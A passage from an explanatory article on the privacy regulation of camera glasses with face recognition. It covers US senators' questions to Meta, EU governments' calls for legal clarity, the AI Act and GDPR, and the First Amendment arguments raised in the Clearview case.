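Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026) reports that Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked Meta about accidental recording, tampering with the glasses' light, and whether the glasses blur faces. They wanted answers by late November. In March, they and Senator Jeff Merkley had sent Meta a letter that directly addressed face recognition. According to Biometric Update's *Senators press Meta on facial recognition plans for smart glasses*, that letter asked how Meta would obtain consent and argued that Americans don't consent to biometric data collection "simply by walking down a public street". It also asked whether users could upload pictures of people they know to build their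 own gallery, according to Computer Weekly's *US lawmakers quiz Meta over 'dangerous' facial recognition plans for smart glasses*.

The five governments (Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain) warned that countries were acting separately and under different laws. That same day, for instance, Austria announced a ban on wearing smart glasses in schools, with exemptions for medical aids. The five asked for clarity on how privacy, AI, consumer and product-safety law apply to camera glasses, and for particular attention to face recognition. They didn't ask for an EU-wide ban, and they acknowledged that the glasses help people with visual impairments.

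EU ministers discussed the paper on 1 December. According to Biometric Update, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned at the meeting that some features of the glasses could count as remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition under the AI Act. The Act bans some uses in these categories and only regulates others, so her warning doesn't mean the EU has banned face recognition in consumer glasses.

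### Whether existing law is enough

Virkkunen also said she was confident in the existing rules. A Commission spokesman had told reporters in September that the EU "already has a robust legal framework", according to Eunews' *Smart glasses* (2026). Noerr argues against new bans by citing Google Street View. Germans once objected to it so strongly that Google offered to blur their houses, and Hamburg's regulator has since ended the automatic blurring. Noerr thinks Germany risks overreacting again. The comparison is weak for face recognition, though, because a picture of a house doesn't let a passer-by learn a stranger's name.

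The main argument for new rules is that the present ones put too much of the burden on the person being filmed. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that people can't opt out of a recording they don't know about, and that they would have to walk up to the wearer to ask for its deletion. A rule that manufacturers must meet before selling the glasses would spare the woman on the train from doing this. It would do little about PimEyes, where the EU already has a ban and mostly needs to enforce it.

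Some proposed changes would weaken her position. Soares reports that EU governments support amending the GDPR to recognise legitimate interest as a ground for training AI, and oppose giving people an unconditional right to object. If these changes become law, companies could more easily train models on footage from glasses, including footage of people who never used the glasses.

In the United States, the main objection to new rules is based on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. People may generally take photographs in public and publish true facts. Clearview argued that searching public photographs deserved similar protection because the company only collected and analysed information that anyone could see. In 2021, an Illinois judge accepted that Clearview's work involved some protected expression but let the case continue. She reasoned that the state could require consent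 for taking someone's biometric data without forbidding anyone to publish or discuss the photographs. The case was settled in 2022, before a higher court could decide the question.

The judge's distinction seems right, and it suggests how a federal law could be written. A law against naming strangers would apply even to a witness who recognises a suspect or a reporter who names a violent police officer. A law that requires consent before software computes a face embedding would leave both free to speak. But it would have stopped the journalists who used PimEyes to find Daniela Klette, the former Red Army Faction member, unless it included an exception for journalism. The GDPR requires EU countries to provide such exemptions where they are necessary for free expression.
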